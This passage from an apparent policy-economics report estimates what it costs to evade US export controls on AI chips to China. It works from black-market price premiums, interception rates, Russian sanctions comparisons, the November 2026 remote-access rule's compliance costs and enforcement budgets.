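In mid-May, the same kind of server had cost more than 4 million yuan, according to Notebookcheck. If the US price stayed constant, the premium fell from about $29,100 per chip to between $11,600 and $20,400 in two months. Part of the early premium was probably scarcity rent, which shrank as more B200 servers reached China. The cost of evasion itself is unlikely to have fallen that much so quickly. Demand may also have weakened. Epoch AI notes that Washington's decision in July to allow H20 sales again seemed at first to reduce demand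 for diverted chips.

Individual deals give a tighter limit on the interception rate. On Epoch AI's list, one seller's roughly 2,000 chips would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million, a premium of $26,500 per chip. Another seller's 4,800 chips would have cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a premium of $10,400 per chip. To break even at the lower premium, a seller can lose at most 12 per cent of its chips if operations cost $4,700 per chip, and at most 21 per cent if they cost $580. These figures come from press reports about people with reasons to exaggerate, but sellers usually exaggerate their success, not how low their prices are.

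The premium should be given in dollars as well as percentages, as an older price shows. In 2023 Reuters reporters found A100 chips on sale in Shenzhen for $20,000, double the usual price, as TechPowerUp recounts. The premium was 100 per cent, twice the 2025 figure, but only $10,000 per chip. With $4,700 of operating cost, the implied interception rate is again about 26 per cent, so the formula does not indicate that evasion became easier between 2023 and 2025, even though the percentage premium halved.

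### The jump in 2026

By mid-2026, a DGX B300, an Nvidia server with eight newer chips, sold in China for more than 8 million yuan, double its price six months earlier. Its US retail price was about $400,000, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which draws on the Financial Times.

Press reports don't convert yuan consistently. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one paragraph and to $67,000 in the next. An analyst who takes one price from each paragraph could mistake a difference in exchange rates for a change in the market. The table below converts all prices at 7.16 yuan per dollar, the rate implied by the 2025 reports. At that rate, 8 million yuan is about $1.12 million and 600,000 yuan is about $84,000.

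Sources also disagree about the US price. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, cites industry sources who put it at $550,000, up from about $500,000 in late 2025. The Financial Times and Reuters may have asked about different configurations. The last column assumes $4,700 of operating cost and no penalty.

| Server and date | Price in China | US price | Premium per chip | Implied interception rate |
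|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, July 2025 | $489,000 | $326,000 | $20,400 | 26% |
| B300, late 2025 | $559,000 | $500,000 | $7,300 | 4% |
| B300, April 2026 | $978,000 | $550,000 | $53,500 | 40% |
| B300, mid-2026 | $1,117,000 | $400,000 | $89,700 | 61% |
| B300, mid-2026, using the April US price | $1,117,000 | $550,000 | $70,900 | 47% |

An interception rate of 61 per cent is hard to believe, because it would mean that authorities stopped about 1.6 chips for every one that arrived. If only 50,000 chips a year were reaching China, far fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, authorities would have had to stop about 78,000, worth $3.9 billion at the US price. By comparison, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling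 Network* (2025). That is about 4,000 chips at $40,000 each, and it counts the chips the network smuggled, not the chips authorities stopped.

Higher operating costs can't easily explain the 2026 price either. If authorities stopped 10 per cent of chips, operating costs and penalties would have to total about $75,700 per chip, sixteen times the $4,700 estimate, to eliminate sellers' profit at the mid-2026 price.

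Most of the 2026 premium is therefore probably scarcity rent. One serious objection is that the market price depends on the marginal supplier's costs, so the least efficient sellers might be spending close to $90,000 per chip while established ones make large profits. We can't rule this out from prices alone. But if the premium is mostly rent, new sellers should enter and the price should fall, as it did in 2025, whereas the premium should last if it reflects the high costs of marginal sellers.

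### Why enforcement can't take all the credit

Enforcement did tighten before prices peaked. The Reuters sources said prices had been climbing since early 2026 and rose sharply after the crackdown on diversion reduced supply. The sources linked the scarcity to the Supermicro charges in March. Tom's Hardware reported that authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia also opened investigations.

Prosecutions can raise prices without stopping many shipments. When they frighten some sellers away, the remaining sellers can charge more even if their own costs haven't changed. That extra profit is scarcity rent, not an evasion cost.

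At the same time, Chinese customs were blocking licensed H200s, so buyers who might have chosen them had to compete for diverted chips, rent computing or switch to Huawei. A worldwide memory shortage made servers more expensive. Demand inside China was also growing fast. According to The Standard, three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times as high as in December.

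A modest change in supply or demand can produce a much larger change in price. Suppose the elasticity of demand for diverted chips is −0.5, a figure borrowed from drug markets because nobody has measured one for chips. The price would then double if buyers wanted 41 per cent more chips at any given price while supply stayed fixed, or if supply fell by 29 per cent while demand stayed fixed. Both could have happened to some extent in early 2026, and we can't tell from the price alone which contributed more.

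Older chips also became more expensive. The price of a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in mid-2026. Anyone who already had such a server in China paid nothing more to get it there, so the increase was profit for the owner, whatever had caused the shortage.

A large delivery of licensed H200s to Chinese buyers would help distinguish between these explanations. If the premium on diverted chips falls as the licensed ones arrive, and US enforcement stays just as strict, then Beijing's import restrictions probably caused much of the earlier increase.

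### Splitting the premium into cost, risk and rent

An analyst needs a value for the expected penalty, F, to split the premium. Arnold & Porter warns of "significant prison exposure" in its account of the December 2025 case, but market prices don't show how much sellers charge for that risk.

Suppose an operation employs five people, each with a 20 per cent chance of spending five years in prison, and each would want $500,000 for every year served. The expected cost is 5 × 0.2 × 5 × $500,000, or $2.5 million. If the operation handles 2,000 chips, that adds $1,250 per chip. A 5 per cent chance that a court confiscates $35,000 of proceeds per chip adds $1,750, which brings F to $3,000. For an operation with the same staff and only 200 chips, the prison risk alone would come to $12,500 per chip because, like the wages of office staff, it is spread over fewer chips.

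The table assumes this $3,000 penalty, an operating cost of $4,700 and an interception rate of 10 per cent. That rate is consistent with the low-premium deal on Epoch AI's list if the seller's large order kept its operating cost down. The table treats the remainder as scarcity rent.

| Part of the premium, per chip | July 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $4,700 | $4,700 |
| Expected penalty | $3,000 | $3,000 |
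| Chips lost on the way | $5,400 | $6,400 |
| Scarcity rent | $7,300 | $75,600 |
| Total premium | $20,400 | $89,700 |

On these assumptions, evasion cost about $13,100 per delivered chip in 2025 and $14,100 in 2026, even though the premium more than quadrupled. The two methods are then compatible, because Grunewald and Aird's $4,700 covers running the operation. The penalty and lost chips add about $8,400 in 2025, and the rest of the price is profit.

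The 2025 result is sensitive to its assumptions. Raising the interception rate from 10 to about 21 per cent would eliminate the rent, and so would an extra $6,600 of operating cost. The 2026 result is much less sensitive. If authorities stopped 30 per cent of chips, the evasion cost would be about $32,400 and the rent would still be $57,200. If the interception rate stayed at 10 per cent but the US price came from Reuters, which reports a higher one than the Financial Times, the rent would be $54,700.

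For 2025, a range of $5,000 to $20,000 per chip is reasonable. The low end is roughly the operating cost with no losses or penalties, and the high end is the whole premium at the highest reported July price. For 2026, the market price gives an upper limit of $70,000 to $90,000, which is too high to be of much use. That year's cost has to be estimated from the inputs, with higher values for interception and penalties if there is evidence that they rose.

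Whether the rent counts as a cost depends on whose costs the analyst is measuring. A Chinese AI company with $1 billion to spend could buy about 16,400 chips at the July 2025 price but only about 7,200 at the mid-2026 price. The company loses the same amount whether the extra money covers the expense of evasion or a reseller's profit. But if the reseller is also Chinese, the profit stays in China, so the country loses less than the company does.

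Such profits also give people a reason to enter the business. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, which models trade under export bans, finds that tighter controls increase the incentive to evade them and that the incentive to re-export is especially strong for high-end products.

### Costs that the price leaves out

Some costs fall on buyers after the sale, so they don't appear in the price. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it provides service and support only for authorised products, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year and nobody can repair them, the average chip loses about 9 per cent of a four-year working life. For a buyer who paid $61,100, that loss is worth about $5,700. If independent repairers could fix half of the failures, the loss would roughly halve.

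The repair loss should be added to the premium, because a buyer who pays $61,100 for a chip without support gets less than a US buyer who pays $40,750 for one with it. Adding it raises the 2025 premium from about $20,400 to about $26,100.

Delay is expensive for buyers too. In April 2026, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $3,300 per chip, so a buyer who waits a month for delivery may lose computing worth that much. This is an upper limit because the rent probably also covers electricity and staff. It is about two and a half times the $1,300 that a 30-day wait costs an exporter of a $40,000 chip.

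Buyers also worry about US sanctions, and the Reuters sources said that many Chinese technology companies therefore avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books. A company that rents the hardware instead pays a higher rent for that protection, while one that gives up on Nvidia has to use weaker chips and rewrite its software. Nobody has published a figure for the extra rent or the cost of switching.

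### What Russia pays for controlled goods

Since 2022, Russia has been buying goods that are under Western export controls, and customs data record the prices it pays. In *From Sanctions to Price Surges*, the Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2025) used these data to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes of rising prices. They compared sanctioned with non-sanctioned goods, and for China and Turkey they also compared exports to Russia with exports to other destinations. The other destinations act as a control group, so if Chinese factories raise their prices for everyone, the increase cancels out.

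Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese export prices to Russia rose by 87 per cent, while prices of similar goods going to other countries rose by 9 per cent, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72 per cent relative to other buyers' prices (1.87 / 1.09 = 1.72). *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) gives the 87 per cent as a median for sanctioned products. It describes the 9 per cent as the increase for exports from other countries, but that figure is for China's sales to other buyers.

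An analyst needs quantities as well as values, because rising prices can make a shrinking trade look like a growing one. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia, for example, rose by 76 per cent over the same period, but the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so the average price roughly doubled.

Higher prices for Russia aren't necessarily evasion costs. China hasn't joined the sanctions, so a Chinese factory that sells its own bearings to Russia is usually not evading anything. It can charge more because its Western competitors have left. *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), by Emlinger and Lefebvre, economists at the French research centre CEPII, tries to measure how much of the increase was profit of this kind. They found that Russia's import prices for strategic goods from countries that hadn't imposed sanctions rose by 122 per cent relative to what other destinations paid. This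 combines a 53 per cent increase in the cost of transport and insurance with an increase of about 45 per cent in the exporter's own price (1.53 × 1.45 ≈ 2.22).

Emlinger and Lefebvre then checked whether the exporter's price had risen because intermediaries were reselling expensive Western goods. Across all products, re-exported goods hadn't become more expensive than others, so they concluded that suppliers had mainly increased their profit margins. For strategic goods alone, they had too little data to tell. The transport figure also has a wide 95 per cent interval, roughly 26 to 87 per cent.

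These percentages don't apply to chips, which are so valuable for their size that ordinary freight hardly affects their price. But the same method would be useful if investigators knew what diverted chips cost on arrival in China, because they could then separate the cost of getting the chips there from the reseller's margin inside the country.

The Russian result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russia's war effort. In 2025, China's prices for Russia were about 300 per cent higher than for its other customers. But for most of the war, the average price Russia paid across all its suppliers was less than 50 per cent above the world price. Both figures can be correct because they compare different sales. Russia was already paying China a premium in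 2021, before most of the controls existed, so the comparison with China's other customers overstates what the controls added.

Differences in quality also make prices hard to compare. Russian companies report that substitutes from China and other countries outside the sanctions are often worse than the goods they replace (Simola 2026, *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*). A customs category can contain both good and bad bearings, so the average price may change because buyers have switched products. Chips are easier to compare, since a B300 is the same product in Shanghai and in Texas, except that the buyer in Shanghai gets no support.

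The control-group method is easy to apply to the B300. Between late 2025 and April 2026, its price rose by 75 per cent in China and by 10 per cent in the United States. The Chinese price therefore rose by 59 per cent relative to the American one (1.75 divided by 1.10). The comparison removes the effect of the memory shortage and anything else that raised prices worldwide, but not the effect of rising Chinese demand or of Beijing's block on the H200.

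To remove those as well, an analyst would need a second comparison with a product that Chinese buyers also want but that US enforcement doesn't affect, like the non-sanctioned goods in Korhonen and Simola's study. Enforcement seems to affect the price of older chips already in China. A100 servers tripled in price while the B300 only doubled, probably because buyers who couldn't get a B300 bought A100s instead. Using A100s as the control would therefore imply that the crackdown had made new chips relatively cheaper.

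## Estimating both costs for rented computing

When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, there is no shipment for customs officers to intercept, so the interception rate in the break-even formula has no direct equivalent. Authorities can only end the service, and by then the customer has used part of it. If unlawful leases run for twelve months and authorities discover three in ten of them, after eight months on average, enforcement prevents 0.3 × 4/12, or 10 per cent, of the rented hours. Discovering the same leases after two months would prevent 25 per cent.

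An analyst also has to convert the cost of diversion into a cost per hour of use before comparing it with renting. The estimated evasion cost for 2025, about $13,100 per diverted chip, comes to 37 cents an hour if the chip runs continuously for four years, and 75 cents if it is idle half the time.

Tenants can also leave quickly, because a monthly contract lets them switch providers the next month, whereas the owner of a diverted chip has paid up front for its whole life. A data centre with burdensome checks may therefore lose customers within weeks, including lawful ones who dislike the paperwork.

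### What the November 2026 rule requires

The remote access rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo ("covered customers"). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give covered customers a total of more than 12 million TPP of computing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. With eight H100s to a server, it takes 95 servers to exceed the limit, while 94 fall just below it. About 300 of the newer B200s would also reach it.

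The limit applies to capacity, not hours. Read literally, the rule requires no licence for a data centre that lets a covered customer use 700 H100s all year (6.1 million chip-hours), but it does require one for a data centre that provides 1,000 H100s for a single week (168,000 chip-hours). The wording is less clear about whether to combine the chips used by several customers at one site. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule and to "an entity" in its explanation. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each would exceed the limit only if counted together, and a cautious operator will count them that way.

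The rule counts capacity at linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that bought chips for other customers needs a licence itself if it later starts supplying covered customers above the limit. The rule applies even when US chips are only a small part of a foreign-made server.

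BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The exemption reduces lost sales but makes monitoring harder, because the same chips can run a recommender and later train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell the two uses apart.

Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so nobody yet knows how many it will approve. The approval rate will affect the rule's cost more than the paperwork will, as the estimates below show.

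### The official estimate for cloud customer checks

The US government has estimated the cost of a related control. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to verify their customers too. The department published its assumptions line by line, and the table gives its main results.

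| Task | Cost per firm | Total for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule (once) | $1,806 | $22,575 to $3.0 million |
| Designing a system of checks (once) | $9,440 | $188,800 to $17.3 million |
| Checking new customers (each year) | $3,894 to $38,940 | $77,880 to $71.5 million |
| Updating the system (each year) | $4,872 to $39,624 | $97,440 to $72.8 million |
| Certifying compliance (each year) | $944 to $2,832 | $18,880 to $5.2 million |

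The yearly items total between $194,200 and $149.5 million. The department dealt separately with the work of educating foreign resellers and processing their reports.

Most of the department's arithmetic can be reproduced, but one printed input is wrong. The department gives 0.3 hours as the time needed to check a new account, but its totals require 0.33 hours, or 20 minutes, which costs $39 per account at $118 an hour. With 0.3 hours, the highest total for checking customers would be $65 million instead of $71.5 million.

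The number of firms matters far more. The high total is 770 times the low one, and assuming 1,837 firms instead of 20 accounts for a factor of 92. (The low estimate starts with 25 firms and assumes that a fifth of them already have such a system.) The department got 1,837 by adding every US telecommunications reseller to its core group of cloud providers, though it acknowledged that most of these resellers don't sell cloud services. The true number is therefore probably much closer to the low end.

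But the low estimate also assumes that each provider opens only 100 accounts a year that need checking. That looks much too low for the largest cloud companies. If 20 providers each opened 100,000 such accounts, the checks alone would cost $78 million at $39 each. Automation would probably reduce this total, but the department assumed that operations managers would do the work by hand and included no cost for software.

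The proposal never took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted or otherwise finalised. The proposal rested on two executive orders. The order behind its requirements for foreign resellers was revoked in January 2025, according to a notice from the Trump administration (2025). The older order, on verifying foreign customers, still appears in a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), so the Commerce Department may still have a legal basis for that part of the proposal.

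The method is a good model for estimating the cost of the 2026 rule, but the figures aren't. The department left out what foreign resellers would spend on their own checks because that cost would fall on foreign companies. Under the 2026 rule, foreign data centres do much of the checking. They also have to find out who owns the customer, which is harder than finding out who the customer is.

### What compliance might cost one data centre

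An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) listed the costs that Thai operators expect. They will have to establish who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the computing power and whether the customer passes access on to others, which requires verification systems and staff who understand foreign regulations. Operators may also be left with unused capacity and delayed projects.

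The source gave no prices, so the table below uses invented ones. It describes a data centre outside the United States with 5,000 H100s. The operator rents the chips out for 80 per cent of the hours in a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, and running a chip costs 50 cents an hour. One of the operator's 40 customers is covered and uses 1,000 chips. The operator applies for a licence, and BIS refuses it.

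| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership checks | 10 hours per customer at $118 | $47,200 |
| Monitoring of use | Two analysts at $150,000 and $200,000 of software | $500,000 |
| Legal advice | 300 hours at $400 | $120,000 |
| Licence application | 200 hours at $150 | $30,000 |
| Lost customer | 1,000 chips idle for three months, then let for 10 per cent less | $6.0 million |

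The first four items come to about $697,000, or 2 cents for each hour the data centre rents out. Losing the customer adds another 17 cents. If BIS had granted the licence, the operator would have avoided nearly nine tenths of the total cost, so an estimate for the whole industry depends mainly on the approval rate and how quickly operators can find other tenants. When chips are scarce, finding a new tenant may take days instead of months.

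About $4.4 million of the $6 million is a loss to the world, because chips standing idle waste computing power. The other $1.6 million is a transfer from the operator to the new tenants through lower rent.

The same analysts and software would cost a smaller data centre, with 800 H100s, about 9 cents an hour instead of 1.4. One with 700 can't cross the threshold at all unless it is linked to others, so the rule spares the smallest operators most of this expense. (Chip shipments to the five countries that BIS considers risky need a licence whatever the size of the data centre.)

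Banks' spending on similar checks can help show whether these figures are plausible. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* notes that other industries already check their customers in similar ways, and banks have done so for decades to prevent money laundering. In 2020 GAO estimated how much 11 US banks spent on complying with anti-money-laundering laws. They spent about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at the three largest. On average, 29 per cent of the compliance cost went on verifying customers' identities.

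The data centre in the example costs about $72 million a year, of which $22 million is running costs and $50 million is depreciation of its chips. Its $697,000 of checks, monitoring and legal work is about 1 per cent of that total, which is within the range for banks.

The comparison is loose, however, because a bank opens thousands of similar accounts, whereas a data centre may have a few dozen large customers with complicated owners. For a business customer, US banks generally have to identify only the people who own at least 25 per cent and one person who controls it. BIS expects data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the countries concerned. Tracing small shareholdings through several holding companies could take far more than the ten hours in the table. But even at 100 hours per customer, the checks would cost $472,000, still much less than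 losing the customer would.

### How foreign rental limited the price of diverted chips

While foreign rental was lawful, it put a ceiling on what a diverted chip was worth to a buyer who could use either. The ceiling is roughly:

hours of use × (hourly rent abroad − hourly running cost at home)

At a rent of $2.50 an hour, a running cost of 50 cents an hour and 35,000 hours of use over four years, the most a buyer would pay for the chip is $70,000. The break-even price in the earlier example was $50,000, so the buyer and an evader could agree on a price. A buyer who could keep the chip busy only 70 per cent of the time would pay at most $49,000, which is below the break-even price, so the trade would not happen. Foreign rental is therefore most attractive to companies that need computing intermittently.

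The ceiling could rise if foreign data centres run out of chips, and it never applied to companies that have to keep their data in China. Both may help explain why B300 servers sold in China for about $139,600 per chip in mid-2026, although foreign rental was still lawful. With a running cost of 50 cents an hour, a chip bought at that price and used continuously for four years costs about $4.50 an hour, so buying makes sense only if renting costs at least as much. In April, B300s in China rented for up to $3,300 per chip per month, which is about the same hourly rate. Buyers at the mid-2026 price were apparently betting that such high rents would last for years, or that they could resell the chips later.

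Rents in China used to be below US prices because diverted chips were plentiful. By July 2026 they matched or exceeded US prices, according to a Financial Times survey that Tom's Hardware reported. Rents could be lower even though the chips themselves cost more in China than in the United States, because the owner of a chip already in China does better to accept any rent above the running cost than to leave it idle. Rents therefore reflect how many usable chips China has compared with how many its companies want, and are a poor guide to the cost of obtaining one more chip.

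Comparing rents in two countries also requires contracts of the same kind. An hour of computing usually costs more on demand than under a one-year contract, and only some contracts include electricity, storage and technical support. An analyst who compares Chinese annual contracts with US on-demand prices could wrongly conclude that renting is cheaper in China.

### What happens when lawful rental ends

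Some providers may rent to covered customers above the limit without a licence, and they will want compensation for the risk. Suppose a provider rents out 1,000 H100s for 80 per cent of the year, or about 7 million GPU-hours. If it has a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 million in penalties and cancelled chip deliveries, its expected loss is $5 million, and it has to add about 71 cents to the hourly rent for each chip to cover that loss. This surcharge is the simplest measure of the evasion cost of rented computing. The customer's cost is higher, because it also risks losing access in the middle of a project.

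The threat of future export restrictions mainly deters providers that want to grow. A company planning to buy $2 billion of Nvidia chips has much more than $50 million to lose, while one that needs no more US chips may have less. An average surcharge would hide this difference, and covered customers would look for the providers with the least to lose.

The rule also affects the market for diverted chips. If the cheapest remaining way to rent costs 71 cents an hour more, the ceiling in the earlier example rises from $70,000 to about $95,000. Buyers then want more diverted chips at every price, while the evasion curve stays where it is. The market moves further along that curve, with more chips diverted, a higher marginal cost and probably more scarcity rent.

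How much further the price of diverted chips would rise depends on where the displaced tenants go. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents abroad. Suppose the true figure is 1 million, the rule ends 40 per cent of that use, and a fifth of the lost demand turns to diverted chips. Buyers would then want another 80,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise demand 17 per cent above Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. With an elasticity of demand of −0.5 and no extra supply, the price would rise by 36 per cent. If sellers instead supplied 1 per cent more for each 1 per cent increase in price, both the price and the quantity would rise by 11 per cent. Buyers would then get about 52,000 extra H100-equivalents, compared with the 400,000 that Chinese companies could no longer rent.

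In this example the rule is still very effective, but an analyst who looked only at rental would overstate its effect by 15 per cent. The share that turns to diverted chips could be much smaller than a fifth, because companies that avoid owning Nvidia hardware for fear of US sanctions may prefer Huawei's chips or smaller leases abroad.

### Measuring avoidance just below the threshold

A data centre that keeps its covered customers just below 760 H100s provides some evidence about the cost of compliance, even though it isn't evading the rule. Economists measure such responses by looking for bunching, an unusual concentration of people or firms just on the favourable side of a threshold. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used the method in a 2016 study of France, where many labour regulations start to apply at 50 employees and far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

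The analyst first counts data centres by how much capacity their covered customers use. Next comes a smooth curve through the counts well away from the threshold, which predicts how many data centres would have been near it without the rule. The difference between the prediction and the actual count measures the response. In this invented example, the threshold is 760:

| H100s used by covered customers | Data centres predicted | Data centres observed |
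|---|---|---|
| 560–660 | 50 | 50 |
| 660–760 | 40 | 62 |
| 760–860 | 30 | 12 |
| 860–960 | 24 | 20 |
| 960–1,060 | 19 | 19 |

There are 22 more data centres than expected just below the threshold and 22 fewer above it, which suggests that 22 operators reduced their capacity to avoid needing a licence. If 18 of them would otherwise have supplied about 810 H100s each, four would have supplied about 910 each, and all now supply 750 each, the rule reduced supply by about 1,700 H100s through this response alone.

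The analyst can also use the same data to estimate the cost of compliance. Crossing the threshold triggers the whole licence requirement at once, so an operator compares the full cost of the requirement with the profit from the extra chips. Suppose the largest operator that cuts back supplies 760 H100s instead of 910. It loses about $263,000 a year if it can rent the other 150 to someone else for 25 cents an hour less, or $2.1 million if they stand idle. Larger operators cross the threshold, so the expected cost of crossing must be close to one of these figures. To tell which, the analyst needs to know how easily operators can find other customers.

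Bunching doesn't show whether people changed what they did or only what they reported. In a 2010 study of US tax returns, Emmanuel Saez found that the taxpayers who bunched at the income where one tax credit reached its maximum were mainly self-employed people, who have more freedom than employees to decide what income they report. If data centres reported their customers' capacity, a cluster at 750 H100s could reflect reduced service, inaccurate reports or both. Electricity records or inspections of a sample of sites would help distinguish between them.

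There are no public data for such a study. An analyst would need to know how much capacity covered customers use at each data centre before and after the rule, who ultimately owns those customers, and how the sites are linked. Licence applications won't supply this, because operators below the threshold don't have to apply, and avoidance would show up among them. BIS would have to ask for reports starting some way below the threshold, for example at 400 H100s. The study would also need many data centres. If five companies control most of the capacity, their individual plans will matter more than any statistical pattern.

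Choosing the earlier period is also difficult. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts a November 12 Reuters story, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity before the rules tightened. Contracts from November would therefore overstate normal demand, and data from the summer would be better. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was mapping lawful foreign rentals in August, so the agency may already have some of that data.

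### How firms and governments see the rule

Supporters of the rule see foreign rental as a gap that made controls on physical chips much less useful. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, even a rule that ended half of the rental would affect about a sixth of China's AI computing.

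The US government was divided over the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for action for months while the Commerce Department stood in the way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations inferred from the unusual announcement that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". An agency that didn't want a rule may enforce it less vigorously, which would lower the costs of both evasion and compliance.

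Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the schedule for training the company's next models. Alibaba said the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. Both companies have an interest in blaming Washington for delays, but executives don't usually volunteer bad news on a call with investors, so Lau's statement is reasonable evidence that the rule affects large customers. Lau also expects Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run. If the rule speeds up that shift, US firms will lose customers who might otherwise have come back.

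Share prices are not enough to determine how large the damage is. Alibaba's US shares fell by 3.98 per cent on November 16, or about $9.3 billion in market value, and Nvidia's fell by 4.12 per cent. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) warns against attributing the falls to the rule in *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*. AMD fell by more than 5 per cent in a weak market that day, and Nvidia was about to publish its results. The site also suggests that the threshold may stop leading AI developers, which often need tens of thousands of chips, but leave smaller training runs and much everyday use of AI models unaffected.

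Cloud companies in Southeast Asia worry about competition as well as paperwork. The Thai industry source expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain customers, because the rule can exempt them from the licence requirement for chip shipments. Business that moves from a local operator to Amazon is a loss for Thailand, but it is mostly a transfer when costs are added up worldwide.

Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" the use of links to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Governments in the region have reason to be cautious, because countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Beijing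 calls the US rule "economic coercion".

Better cost figures may come from the public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027. Operators have a strong incentive to give high estimates, as the commenters on the first chip rule did. The most useful comments will state how many customers a company has checked, how many hours the checks took and how long its chips went unrented after a tenant left.

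## Working out what another dollar of enforcement buys

Advocates of more enforcement spending often compare the current budget with the trade it has to stop. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, contrasts the $2.5 billion Supermicro case with the $122 million the federal government spends each year on export enforcement. The ratio is about 20 to 1, but the figures measure different things. The $2.5 billion is what a front company paid the manufacturer for servers over two years, not what the evaders received. The $122 million pays for one year of enforcement across all controlled products.

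Grunewald and Fist make a fairer comparison by using profits. If evaders moved 100,000 chips in 2024 and sold them at 1.3 times their original price, they made a gross profit of about $900 million, or $9,000 per chip. That is more than 16 times the $55 million that BIS had for enforcement that year. Three reported cases alone brought in an estimated $140 million. Grunewald and Fist conclude that smugglers can probably spend over fifteen times as much on their operations as BIS can on enforcing the chip controls.

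Sellers could spend all their gross profit on evading the controls, but they have little reason to. Gross profit is what they have left after buying the chips. Some of it pays for transport, staff and lost shipments, and the rest is income they would rather keep. The ratio of gross profit to the enforcement budget also falls from 16 to about 7 if the budget is $122 million instead of $55 million.

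Even a perfectly accurate ratio would help little in deciding whether to spend more. Two countries could each have diversion worth 20 times the enforcement budget. In one, inspectors might have a long list of suspicious sites and no money to visit them, so another $10 million would prevent thousands of diversions. In the other, inspectors might have already followed every lead, so the same $10 million would prevent almost none.

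The Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* has a similar problem. It recommends another $44.6 million a year for BIS and says this is probably "one of the best opportunities available anywhere in U.S. national security". It compares that sum with the tens of billions of dollars the United States was spending to help Ukraine destroy Russian weapons, many of which contain US technology. The comparison makes $44.6 million look small, but it isn't an estimate of how many weapons or chips the money would stop.

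Grunewald and Fist come closer to a marginal estimate by asking what would make a larger budget pay for itself. The White House had requested $313 million for BIS, an increase that is also $122 million. They calculate that the increase would cover its own cost if it led to civil penalties for 2,100 H100s a year, or about $58,000 per chip. That is less than 2 per cent of the chips they think evaders diverted in 2024. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so they seem to assume that it would impose and collect close to the maximum fine on a $30,000 chip. Fine revenue is also the wrong measure of what enforcement achieves, because fines are transfers and depend on violations, so an agency that deterred every diversion would collect nothing.

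### What $50 million might prevent

The cost per chip prevented is the extra money spent on a measure, divided by the number of chips it keeps from forbidden buyers. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird proposed raising BIS's budget by roughly $50 million, partly to pay for measures such as a chip registry, and expected this to make large-scale diversion much less likely. The table assumes that the $50 million is spent every year and uses Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 diverted chips in 2025, though the true number could be less than half or more than double that. The share of those diversions that the spending would prevent is a pure guess.

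| Share prevented | Chips prevented | Cost per chip prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,800 | $17,900 |
| 10% | 28,000 | $1,790 |
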